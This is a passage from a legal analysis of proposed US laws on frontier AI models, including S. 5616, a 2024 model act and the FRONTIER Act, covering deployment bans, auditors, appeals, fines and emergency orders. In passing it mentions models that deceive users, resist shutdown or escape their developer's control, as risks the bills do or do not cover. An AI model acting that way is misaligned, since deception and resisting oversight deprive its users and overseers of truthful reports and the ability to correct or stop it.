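The model act would let the Administrator skip the waiting period by determining that a delay would interfere with reducing or containing a major security risk. Existing law has exceptions for emergencies and national security, but the President must invoke them by executive order. Courts probably could not review the Administrator's determination, because Section 805 of the Congressional Review Act bars judicial review of determinations made under the Act, and most courts have taken the bar literally. Developers could still challenge the rule itself, but it would already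 be in force. Mowshowitz found the shortcut reasonable, partly because he believed that a court could review the determination.

A second change would let the agency reissue a rule that Congress had rejected. The new rule would not count as substantially the same if the agency varied "at least one material threshold or material consequence" by 20%. Suppose Congress rejected a rule that required permits above 10^25 operations. The agency could reissue it with a threshold of 1.2 × 10^25 and change nothing else. It could even make the rule stricter by lowering the threshold to 8 × 10^24. A 20% change in computing power is trivial, since the act's own tiers differ by factors of ten or more.

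Mowshowitz agreed with Chilson on this point. He called the 20% test "shenanigans", especially when combined with the power to skip the waiting period, and said the drafters should delete it. Instead, he suggested, an agency should have to flag a new rule that resembles a rejected one, so that Congress could send it back or change its mind.

The clause is bad policy but probably lawful. Congress wrote the ban on similar rules and can define what "similar" means. Congress could also pass a resolution rejecting the reissued rule, but the President could veto it, and usually would if his own Administrator had written the rule. Congress has mostly used the 1996 law just after a new President takes office, to cancel rules from the previous administration. The ban stops a later administration from bringing those rules back, and the 20% clause would remove most of that protection.

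Agencies can manage without such a clause. In 2017, Congress rejected a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that required oil, gas and mining companies to disclose their payments to governments. Another statute still required the commission to have a rule on the subject, so in 2020 it adopted one with substantial changes and explained how the new version differed. An AI agency could also revise a rejected rule substantially and explain the differences.

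The draft also has two mistaken cross-references. It cites section 802(b)(2) of the 1996 law for the ban on similar rules, but that ban is in section 801(b)(2). Another paragraph preserves the emergency powers "granted by Section 11", but section 11 covers appeals. A court would probably correct both mistakes.

### Asking courts to rewrite the act

Many statutes have a severability clause, which tells courts to keep the rest of the law if they find one part unconstitutional. The model act's clause states that even a short interruption in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm. The rest of the act should stay in force unless that would hinder efforts to reduce major security risks. If striking a provision would leave the act ineffective, courts should "amend that portion of the Act" to reduce risk as far as the Constitution permits.

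Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher, read this as a claim that "AI is too scary to follow the constitution". That reading is unfair, because the text tells courts to stay within the Constitution. Mowshowitz also disliked the clause at first, but then decided it was good law. He noted that it is weaker in one respect than the standard version, because it lets a court strike down more of the act if the remainder would make things worse. He also liked letting judges repair a defective provision according to Congress's purpose. He argued that if the Supreme Court had held in 2012 that the health insurance mandate was not a tax, letting the Court turn it into one would have been sensible.

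Courts would not accept the job of rewriting the statute, even if Congress asked them to. The Constitution gives them power to decide cases, and rewriting a statute is a legislative task that Congress can't transfer to judges simply by request. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court declined to cure a constitutional defect by trimming an agency's powers until the defect disappeared, because such "editorial freedom" belongs to the legislature.

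Judges can still do some of what the drafters wanted. They can choose a reading that makes a provision valid, if the words reasonably allow it, which is how the Court actually upheld the insurance mandate. They can also refuse to enforce a provision where it is unconstitutional and leave it in force elsewhere. If applying the act's moratorium to published research papers violated the First Amendment, a court could exempt the papers and let the moratorium on training continue. But if a court found that Congress had given the agency too little guidance on scoring, it couldn't write a pass mark into the act.

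The instruction to keep the rest of the act only when that reduces risk would also be hard to apply. Normally a court considers whether the remaining provisions can function and whether Congress would have wanted them on their own. Here it would have to predict, for example, whether deployment permits without training permits would reduce risk or just push developers to keep powerful models for internal use. A judge has no good way to answer that, and would probably follow the usual presumption in favor of striking down as little as possible.

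The request to amend would be most dangerous in the criminal provisions. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), South Carolina's highest court had expanded a trespass law to cover people who stayed at a lunch counter after the owner asked them to leave, and applied the new reading to two Black students for an earlier sit-in. The Supreme Court reversed their convictions because they had no fair warning that the law covered their conduct. Prosecutors would face the same problem if they charged a developer under emergency-order rules that a judge had rewritten after the developer acted. Congress would do better to write its own fallback provisions, such as a narrower moratorium that takes effect if a court strikes down the general one.

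## The 2024 Romney bill: a deployment ban with an appeal to the Secretary

Senator Romney's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) would give the government a much narrower power than the 2024 model act. A Commerce Department official could ban the release of a frontier model only because of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Developers wouldn't need permits for hardware, training or possessing weights. Romney introduced the bill with fellow Republican Jerry Moran, Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and independent Angus King.

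The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, led by an Under Secretary of Commerce with national security experience. The President would nominate the Under Secretary, subject to Senate confirmation. The Office would set mandatory standards for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers would have to protect their models' weights under federal cybersecurity standards.

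### What could justify a ban

The bill uses the same 10^26 threshold as S. 2938 and covers models above it that are general-purpose or designed for subjects like biology, chemistry, nuclear development or hacking. A covered model must also be "accessible to users in the United States". Read literally, that condition would exempt unreleased models, which are the ones the Office is supposed to review. A court would very likely reject this reading, because the bill also counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to start a training run, long before anyone could use the model.

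Within a year of enactment, the Under Secretary must design an evaluation for developers to run on their own models. It measures whether a model raises any of the five listed risks above a baseline, which the bill defines as a person's ability to create such a threat without access to a covered model. For example, a model that repeats a recipe a biology student could find in a library adds little risk, but one that also works out why the student's experiment failed may add a great deal.

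The bill doesn't specify whose ability sets the baseline, and a model might help a novice enormously but a trained virologist hardly at all. The baseline would also rise over time, because a person without a covered model can still use models below the threshold. By Kaplan's account, those include some of Anthropic's leading models of 2026, so any dangerous help they give would count toward the baseline. A larger model would then count as adding risk only if it was more dangerous than those. This is reasonable in one way, since banning the larger model would achieve little while the smaller ones stayed on sale, but it also makes the test easier to pass as uncovered models get more dangerous.

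The Under Secretary assesses the developer's results with standardized rubrics, which the Office must send to Congress. The Under Secretary can ban the model only if they find that it poses "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security of the five listed kinds. If a developer broke the cybersecurity rules for its weights, the Under Secretary could fine it but couldn't ban its model for that reason alone. A tendency to deceive users or resist shutdown wouldn't justify a ban either, unless it created one of the five risks.

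### The steps and deadlines

1. The developer runs the evaluation and sends the Under Secretary a written notice with the results.
2. The Under Secretary may open a review but doesn't have to. During a review, the developer must hand over any further materials that the Under Secretary considers necessary.
3. The Under Secretary must finish the review within 90 days of accepting the notice.
4. The Under Secretary must tell the developer the result within 5 days of finishing. A developer whose model is banned must also get an explanation, with any technical feedback the Under Secretary considers appropriate.
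5. The developer may ask for a second review. The Under Secretary must conduct it, give it priority and finish within 90 days of receiving the request.
6. The developer may also ask the Secretary of Commerce to review the ban. The Secretary has 90 days to confirm or change it.

The first 90-day period starts when the Under Secretary accepts the notice, so an overloaded Office could gain time by returning notices as incomplete. It couldn't delay a second review this way, because that period starts on receipt.

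A ban issued after the Under Secretary's 90-day deadline would probably still be valid. In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), the Supreme Court let the Labor Department pursue misspent grant money even though it had missed a 120-day statutory deadline for its decision. The 5-day limit is stricter, because the bill makes timely notice a condition of the ban. An Under Secretary who sent the notice on the sixth day would arguably have lost the power to ban that model.

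### Whether a developer could release during the review

Although the bill calls the process a "pre-deployment review", no provision requires the developer to wait for the result before deploying the model. Section 9(a) forbids deploying a model only if the Under Secretary has already banned it. Section 8(d) requires a person "seeking to deploy" a model to evaluate it and send the notice, but it sets no interval between the notice and the release. On this text, a developer could release the model on the same day it sends the notice.

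The government would argue that this reading makes the review pointless. A court would take that argument seriously, but would also know that Congress writes waiting periods when it wants them. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, for example, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then usually wait 30 days before completing it. S. 5616 has no such provision. The bill's criminal penalty of up to 10 years in prison also applies only to knowingly deploying a model that the Under Secretary has banned, so prosecutors couldn't use it against a developer that released its model before any ban.

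Section 8(e) offers a partial fix by letting the Secretary set timelines for the section's duties. A rule requiring notice at least 95 days before release would leave time for a normal review. It would probably be valid, and a developer that ignored it would risk a fine of up to $1 million a day. But the Secretary doesn't have to write such a rule, and without one there is no waiting period.

The gap matters most for open models. If a company runs its model on its own servers, a ban after release would probably force it to cut off access, because the bill defines deployment to include providing access. But if a developer has already published the model's weights, nobody can retrieve the copies. The developer of a dangerous open model would therefore have the strongest reason to release quickly. Congress could close the gap by adding one sentence that forbids deployment until the review period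 ends.

### What the bill leaves out

The bill doesn't mention a hearing, so the APA wouldn't require a trial-type hearing. The developer would have no statutory right to see the government's evidence or answer it before the ban.

Due process probably requires more than that, because a ban under S. 5616 takes away a freedom the developer already has. The developer may release its model unless the government stops it, whereas a first-time applicant for a license has to show that the law entitles it to approval.

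The closest precedent is probably *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). President Obama, citing national security, had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects it had bought near a Navy site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and rebut it before the President decided. The Office could grant developers the same right by regulation. This would add little work, since the developer would have produced most of the evidence itself.

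The bill also gives the Secretary of Commerce no standard for deciding an appeal. The Secretary may confirm or change the ban "as the Secretary considers appropriate" and doesn't have to give reasons. Section 555 of the APA normally requires an agency to state its grounds when it denies a request, but not when it affirms an earlier denial. The Secretary could therefore uphold a ban in a one-line decision, and a court reviewing the ban would have to rely on the Under Secretary's explanation.

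A Secretary who lifted a ban as a favor to a company would be harder to check, because the company wouldn't sue and a safety group would struggle to show the concrete injury that federal courts require of a plaintiff. The Secretary's power to reverse the Under Secretary avoids any problem under *Arthrex*, but drafters could keep that power and still require the Secretary to apply the same criteria and publish reasons.

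The bill contains no emergency power. The Under Secretary could finish reviewing an unreleased model in a day, because 90 days is only the maximum. But a review begins only when a developer sends notice, so the Office would have no clear way to act against a model that was on sale before the law took effect, or one that it had reviewed, allowed and later found to be dangerous. The Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the law, but a developer that had met every requirement wouldn't have broken it.

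### From the ban to the courthouse

The bill mentions courts only in section 9(b), which lets the Attorney General enforce the law in federal district courts. It doesn't provide for suits by developers, so a developer would have to rely on the APA to sue. A ban is clearly final agency action, so the developer could challenge it in a district court under the arbitrary-and-capricious test.

Courts would probably review a decision under this bill even if the government objected that judges shouldn't second-guess national security decisions, because courts presume that Congress allows review and the bill contains criteria that a judge can apply. Congress has barred review when it wanted to. The statute in *Ralls*, for example, shields the President's own decisions on foreign investments from review, although the court still heard the company's due process claim.

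A court victory would help a developer more under S. 5616 than under a permit system. If a court cancels a ban, the developer can release its model immediately, unless the Under Secretary bans it again, whereas an applicant that overturns the refusal of a permit still has no permit. Because suspending a ban would also allow immediate release, a judge would hesitate to do so while the case was pending, especially for an open model.

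The AI developer wouldn't have to appeal to the Secretary before suing. The leading case is *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993). Gordon Darby, a South Carolina property developer, had used straw purchasers to get federal mortgage insurance despite a limit on rental properties. An administrative law judge barred him from federal programs for 18 months. Darby could have asked the Secretary of Housing and Urban Development to review the decision, but he went straight to court, and an appeals court ruled that he had to use the internal appeal first. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, because neither a statute nor an agency rule required the appeal.

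S. 5616 provides that a banned developer "may request" the Secretary's review, which makes the appeal optional. The Under Secretary could adopt a rule making it mandatory, but the APA would then require the Under Secretary to suspend the ban during the appeal, so the developer could release the model. An official who thought the model could help build a biological weapon would not accept that. If Congress wants the Secretary to rule before a court does, it has to require the appeal in the statute, which can also keep the ban in force in the meantime.

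A developer could still lose time by filing an optional request. The Supreme Court noted in *Darby* that filing a request for reconsideration makes an agency's order nonfinal. A request for a second review under S. 5616 closely fits that rule. In *Acura of Bellevue v. Reich* (1996), the federal appeals court in San Francisco applied the same principle to an optional internal appeal. A developer that requested a second review or filed an internal appeal would probably have to wait for a decision before suing, and the ban would stay in force in the meantime.

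The right choice depends on the reason for the Under Secretary's decision. If the Under Secretary found a weak safeguard, the developer should fix it and ask for a second review, because a court would look only at the evidence the Office had. If the Under Secretary relied on a risk other than the five listed, a lawsuit makes more sense. An appeal to the Secretary suits a developer with a policy argument that the Under Secretary has no authority to consider, such as the model's military value.

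### Why narrow criteria are easier to defend

A ban under S. 5616 would be easier to defend in court than a low score under the model act. The Under Secretary would decide only whether the developer has done enough about five kinds of risk, and must base that decision on the evaluation results. The model act's panels would have to justify the points they give for a long list of factors.

The required explanation also helps. Under *SEC v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), a court judges an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave when it acted, so government lawyers can't later replace a poor explanation with a better one. Suppose the Under Secretary wrote that untrained testers completed six steps toward making a nerve agent with the model's help and only two without it. A judge could check whether the results support the finding and would defer to the Office on the science. The explanation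 would be less useful if the key evidence were classified, and the bill doesn't address that case.

Narrow criteria also protect developers. If the Under Secretary's explanation cited a company's politics or its refusal of a government contract, there would be a standard ground for overturning the decision, because Congress did not intend those factors to be considered. An official could still hide such a motive behind a technical finding, but would need test results to support it.

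The bill doesn't define how much mitigation is sufficient, but a developer's argument that this gives the agency too little guidance would be weak. In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court read "sufficient" as setting both a minimum and a maximum for the telephone charges. A court could read S. 5616 the same way, so that the Under Secretary couldn't demand more safeguards than are needed to deal with the listed risks.

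Because the list is narrow, officials couldn't respond to a danger the sponsors left out, such as a model that escapes its developer's control. The Under Secretary would have to study new risks and report on them every two years, but only Congress could add one to the list.

### Fines without a jury

Under section 9(d), the Under Secretary must fine anyone who violates the law or its regulations up to $1 million a day. In S. 2938 the same sum is the minimum, so a small developer would have much less reason to call the Romney bill's fine excessive. The legal problem is that an agency official imposes the fine, while the Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law" over more than twenty dollars.

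The Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy* (2024) limited such fines. The commission had found in an in-house proceeding that George Jarkesy, an investment adviser, had committed securities fraud, and it fined him and his firm $300,000. Six justices held that Jarkesy and his firm had a right to a jury trial. The majority looked mainly at the remedy, reasoning that only courts of law traditionally imposed fines meant to punish or deter. It found further support in the claim's close resemblance to common-law fraud. It also refused to apply the "public rights" exception, which lets Congress leave matters such as immigration, customs and public benefits to agencies.

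The fines in S. 5616 are plainly meant to punish and deter. The government's best answer would be *Atlas Roofing* (1977), in which the Court let a federal agency fine employers for breaking workplace safety rules. In *Jarkesy*, the majority distinguished that case because those rules, such as the required slope of a trench wall in different soils, did not come from the common law. A duty to test a model for help with weapons doesn't either, though a fine for submitting false test results would closely resemble a fraud case. But the majority expressly left open whether the Court's later decisions had already overruled *Atlas Roofing*, and according to a post on Notice & Comment, the Chief Justice "seems to bury" it.

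In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency can still have a role in penalties. The Federal Communications Commission had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million over their handling of customers' location data. In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc*, eight justices upheld this procedure because the orders don't oblige anyone to pay. A company can ignore the order, and the government can collect only by suing and proving its case to a jury. S. 5616 lacks most of the provisions that mattered to the Court.

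| Question | FCC orders | Fines under S. 5616 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the agency consider a written reply first? | Yes | Not specified |
| Must the government win a new trial before it can collect? | Yes, with a jury available | Not specified |
| Does a company pay more if it refuses to pay? | No | Not specified, but refusal might count as a new violation |
| Can the agency hold an unpaid order against the company elsewhere? | No | Not specified, and reviews of later models include a check on compliance |

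The government could ask a court to fill these gaps in the bill's favor. Section 9(d) gives the Under Secretary no express power to seize money, so perhaps the Attorney General would have to sue for it under section 9(b), and the developer would get a jury in that suit. A court might accept this reading to save the clause. But general federal debt-collection law lets agencies charge interest on unpaid fines and deduct the fines from other federal payments to the debtor, and a developer with government contracts could lose money that way before any trial. Unless a court ruled out those methods, the clause would look more like the one in *Jarkesy* and would probably fail.

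A pending Supreme Court decision could also affect section 9(d). The Labor Department fined Sun Valley Orchards, a New Jersey farm, about half a million dollars over its treatment of foreign workers on temporary visas, and a federal appeals court ruled that the department's in-house judges had no power to decide the case. The Supreme Court heard arguments on November 10, 2026, and the justices seemed divided, according to NPR's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (2026). If the government loses, section 9(d) will be very hard to defend. A government win might not help the section much, because the Court could rely on the case's link to immigration, which the regulation of AI models lacks.

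Drafters can avoid this dispute by having the Attorney General sue for civil penalties in court. California's 2025 frontier AI law does this, and only the state attorney general can bring the suit. In a federal version, a jury would decide whether the developer broke the law, and under *Tull v. United States* (1987) the judge could then set the amount of the penalty. One drawback, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), is that the Justice Department may decline to sue because of limited resources or other priorities. Congress could instead let the agency bring its own suits, or let the accused company choose between the agency and a federal court.

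The right to a jury would not delay a ban, because it covers fines but not injunctions. The Attorney General could immediately ask a judge to stop the release of a banned model and seek fines later.

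## Private auditors as gatekeepers: the 2025 model act and the FRONTIER Act

The Romney bill has a Commerce Department official judge a model's safety. Two later proposals give much of that work to private auditors. Under the Center for AI Policy's 2025 model act, a developer couldn't get a permit without an auditor's approval. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, also requires the largest developers to hire auditors, but they can release a model even if their auditor objects.

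### The 2025 model act

The Center for AI Policy (2025) announced its Responsible AI Act on April 29, 2025. The full text is hard to find now that the group has closed, so the announcement is the most detailed account readily available. It describes a permit system for large general-purpose models, with exemptions for narrow systems and for developers that spend less than $1 billion on training.

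Before a developer could get a deployment permit, independent auditors would have to confirm that it had adequate safeguards against catastrophic outcomes. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing the permit. The announcement doesn't define "adequate" or explain who would choose the auditors or how a developer could appeal. If the act itself has no appeal provision, a developer refused a permit would have to sue the agency under the APA.

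The auditors' role is the main change from the 2024 act, in which private evaluators only assisted the panels of judges who scored each application.

The new act also replaces tiers based on computing power with a spending test. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, and $1 billion buys about 7 × 10^26. Going by Kaplan's figures, an exemption applied to each model separately would therefore exclude most of Anthropic's 2026 models from the act, while one based on a developer's total spending would leave any leading laboratory covered. A per-model test would also loosen over time, because a fixed dollar amount buys more computation every year as chips improve.

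The 2025 act keeps emergency powers but adds compensation for innocent parties. A developer that had followed the rules and still had to shut down its model would presumably qualify, which would make it less likely to sue over the taking of its property. The act also sets security standards for data centers and a standard of care for lawsuits over harm from AI.

The Center for AI Policy called these measures "something like the minimum set of policies" needed to protect humanity, but conceded that they were ambitious for Congress in mid-2025. Soon afterward Green-Lowe warned that the group would have to close within 30 days unless it found new funding, and it did close. A former employee's post, *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, attributes the closure partly to the group's mistakes, such as hiring too quickly, and partly to funders who prefer research to advocacy.

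### Who registers and who needs a license

The FRONTIER Act, whose text LegiScan links to, puts developers in three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the ones below it.

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report on each new model no later than the release, and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
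- A large frontier developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must register, publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with that framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance.
- A very large frontier developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. Only these companies must hire a licensed IVO, which judges whether their safety measures are good enough.

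A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement lists the company's names, offices, major owners and contacts, but nothing about its models. The bill gives officials no ground for rejecting a complete statement, so the developer doesn't need their consent. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, a tenth of the minimum in Warner's S. 5061.

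Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, said it focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The claim about the most advanced models has looked doubtful since Kaplan's disclosure, because some models at the frontier took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The bill directs officials to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency when they review the threshold, but it only lets them raise the threshold, and such gains are a reason to lower it.

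### How an auditor gets and loses its license

The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, would license the IVOs. An applicant submits a plan covering its benchmarks and methods, how it will keep them current, how it will prescribe and check corrective actions, and who will do the work. To grant a license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

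No applicant could meet the literal wording, because an auditor can't ensure that a developer follows its advice. A court would probably require only methods good enough to detect inadequate safeguards. But an official who disliked the audit system could use the literal wording to refuse every applicant. That would stop the audits entirely, because the duty to hire an IVO begins no earlier than one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on work.

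Officials might also have honest doubts about applicants. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that even the best outside assessments of AI lack key features standard in more established industries. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited time to continuous verification that could withstand deception. The FRONTIER Act leaves the Under Secretary to set the minimum requirements for assessments by rule.

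The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license after finding any of the following:

- its plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- it has departed from the plan in a way that seriously weakens its work;
- a material change has compromised its independence from the industry;
- models it verified fall short of acceptable mitigation, unless it shows that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and that the developer's failure to make them was the cause;
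- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it has broken its other duties under the verification section.

The bill provides no hearing before an IVO loses its license, although it does provide one for a developer subject to an emergency order. The APA wouldn't require a trial-type hearing either, since the bill doesn't require a decision "on the record". But section 558(c) of the APA normally guarantees notice and a chance to comply, which could be enough for an IVO with outdated methods to keep its license.

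As a license holder, the IVO would probably have a due process right to see the evidence and respond before a decision. A dispute over outdated benchmarks could be decided on written submissions, as in Eldridge's case. If the dispute were over whether the IVO had given a warning that a developer later ignored, the two companies might give conflicting accounts, and the IVO would have a good argument for being allowed to question witnesses. If the IVO lost, it could sue under the APA.

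An IVO's clients also have a stake in the process, because they must keep a licensed IVO and the bill gives them no grace period to replace one that has lost its license.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons, certain harmful acts without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the control of the developer or a user.

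This standard permits a great deal of risk if a model is useful enough. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people, or an expected 100 deaths a year. If an auditor valued each life at $13 million, roughly the figure federal agencies use, the expected loss would be $1.3 billion. A model with $20 billion in public benefits would pass easily. If the benefits already outweigh the risk, the test also doesn't require a cheap safeguard that would halve that risk.

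The standard is clear enough to survive a claim that Congress gave too little guidance, but it is hard to apply. An IVO would need to forecast a model's economic and medical benefits as well as its dangers, and the bill doesn't specify whose benefits count or over what period. Two IVOs could test the same model, agree on every result and still reach opposite conclusions because one expected larger benefits. Technical auditors would be better suited to applying a rule that required developers to keep a defined risk below a set level and to adopt any safeguard whose cost was small compared with the risk it removed.

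Developers choose their own IVOs, so they could favor more optimistic ones, and the bill doesn't stop them from replacing an IVO after a bad report. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a conflict of interest and argues for mandatory liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own money on their assessments. The bill would instead make IVOs immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed. The exception covers deaths and serious injuries caused by an IVO's willful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

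The threat of losing its license gives an IVO some reason to be strict, but the Under Secretary would usually discover a lenient audit only after something had gone wrong. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have the government assign the auditors, so that a developer could not shop for a friendly one even if it still paid the bill.

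### What follows a bad assessment

The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least twice a year. It must also file a supplemental report if new information undermines its earlier conclusions or the developer's response to them.

| Step | Regular assessment | Supplemental report |
|---|---|---|
| IVO reports to the developer and the Under Secretary | At least every 6 months | Within 7 days of deciding that an earlier conclusion or response no longer holds |
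| Developer tells the IVO how it will respond | Within 14 days of receiving the report | Within 7 days of receiving the report |
| IVO gives its opinion of that response | Within 7 days | Within 7 days |
| Developer sends its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary | Within 30 days of receiving the report | Within 21 days of receiving the report |

None of these deadlines depends on a release date, so a developer could finish and release a model between two regular reports. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, but the bill doesn't require the developer to wait for the result.

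A bad assessment doesn't block a release either. A very large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million a day if it fails to hire an IVO, refuses it access, misses a response deadline or doesn't publish a redacted copy of the report. The bill sets no fine for failing the assessment or declining to make the recommended changes. According to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the longer draft that preceded the bill also relied on disclosure and licensed auditors rather than government approval.

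A bad report could still lead to a court order. Developers must comply with their own frameworks, which explain how they decide whether to deploy a model. If a framework committed the developer to hold back any model above a certain risk level, and the IVO found that a new model exceeded that level, the Attorney General could sue to enforce the commitment. A developer could avoid this by writing a vaguer framework, as long as it met the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours for a possible emergency order.

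The Under Secretary might try to turn the audits into a license by requiring every framework to include a promise not to release a model without a favorable opinion from an IVO. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the rulemaking power as "narrow", which a developer would quote in court. The bill's text is less clear, because it lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks without listing any limits. A judge would probably still reject the rule, because the bill sets up a detailed audit system and gives only the Secretary an express power to stop a model.

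### Whether private auditors can hold this power

The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the constitutional limit on giving government power to private bodies to two coal cases. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their workers negotiate wages and hours that also bound smaller producers. The Court objected that Congress had given private companies power over competitors with opposing interests. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld a revised law under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

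The Supreme Court relied on the same distinction in *Consumers' Research*, treating the private company's figures as nonbinding advice to the FCC. The Court held that the FCC's approval was enough, "regardless of how freely given", rejecting the challengers' complaint that the FCC approved whatever it received. An overworked AI agency that nearly always followed its auditors would therefore probably pass the private delegation test, though a court could overturn a particular decision as arbitrary if the agency hadn't explained it.

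The 2025 model act satisfies this test when an audit is favorable, because the agency still decides whether to issue the permit. According to the announcement, the agency could also demand more than the auditor did, but nothing suggests that it could issue a permit after an unfavorable audit. If it could not, a private company could keep a model off the market with no public official able to overrule it.

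In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust v. Roberge* (1928), the Supreme Court struck down a Seattle requirement that a charity get consent from the owners of two-thirds of the nearby property before building a larger home for elderly poor people. The Court objected that the neighbors could refuse for any reason and that no official could review their refusal. The model act is easier to defend because an auditor would have to apply a legal standard, but there would still be no review of the auditor's decisions.

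The government could point to college accreditation, since students can't get federal aid unless a private accreditor approves their college. Courts have generally tolerated that system, and a federal judge dismissed Florida's challenge to it in 2024. But a college without accreditation can still teach, while a developer without a favorable audit couldn't release its model.

A right to appeal might not be enough if the agency acted too late. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that polices securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA accused Alpine Securities, a brokerage, of violating an order to stop charging customers improper fees, and began expedited proceedings to expel it. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business before the SEC could review the decision. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*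 (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington held that Alpine was likely to win its private delegation claim on this point. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, but let FINRA's hearing go ahead.

*Alpine* was a preliminary ruling about a firm already in business, so it would most help a developer that had to withdraw an existing model after a bad audit. A developer waiting to release a new model would lose time rather than its business. Congress could answer both objections by letting a developer take an unfavorable audit directly to the agency, setting a short deadline for the agency's decision, and allowing the agency to issue the permit if it explained why the auditor was wrong. The auditor's view would still matter, because a court would expect the agency to respond to it.

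The FRONTIER Act is much less vulnerable to this challenge because its auditors, the IVOs, have little power. An IVO can't forbid a release, impose a fine or sue a developer. It reports to the Under Secretary and can refer violations to the Attorney General. Only the Secretary can issue an emergency order. The bill also requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry, so it avoids the conflict between competitors that troubled the Court in *Carter Coal*.

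Federal appeals courts disagree about how closely an agency must supervise a private enforcer. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act lets a private authority investigate, fine and sue people in the racing industry, with review by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the authority's enforcement powers were unconstitutional. It reasoned that the authority could start cases without the FTC's approval, and that review at the end came too late to put the FTC in charge. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati, upheld the law in *State of Oklahoma v. United States*, partly because an administrative law judge and the FTC could review each sanction.

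Both sides asked the Supreme Court to intervene, and their requests were still pending in early September, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, by government lawyers Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026), describes the authority's job as proposing rules and assisting the FTC. The FRONTIER Act would probably survive even the Fifth Circuit's stricter approach. An IVO has a legal right to a developer's records and systems, which resembles a power to investigate, but a developer could refuse a demand it thought unreasonable, and only a government lawyer could take the developer to court. The 2025 model act would be at greater risk if the Supreme Court adopted the Fifth Circuit's view, because the auditors under that act would act before the agency did.

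Some policymakers want a stronger private regulator for AI, modeled on FINRA, with mandatory membership and binding rules. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA itself violates the Appointments Clause because it enforces federal law without properly appointed officers. That argument goes further than *Alpine* and would be hard to apply to IVOs, because their staff hold no government office and each IVO is one of several private firms that contract with developers. The 2025 act's auditors would have more authority, but they too would apparently hold no government position, so a developer would do better to rely on the private delegation rule.

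## Emergency orders in the 2026 House and Senate proposals

Under the FRONTIER Act, a private auditor must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The auditor can't stop a model, but Section 8 lets the Secretary respond with an emergency order. A second House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, and Senate negotiators have discussed a power to block releases. Each of these powers could let the government stop a company's main product before the company had a full hearing. Due process allows this only under certain conditions.

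### What the Secretary must find

The FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover every company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those too small to need a licensed auditor. An order could cut off only certain users, uses or means of access, or apply only while a named safeguard is missing.

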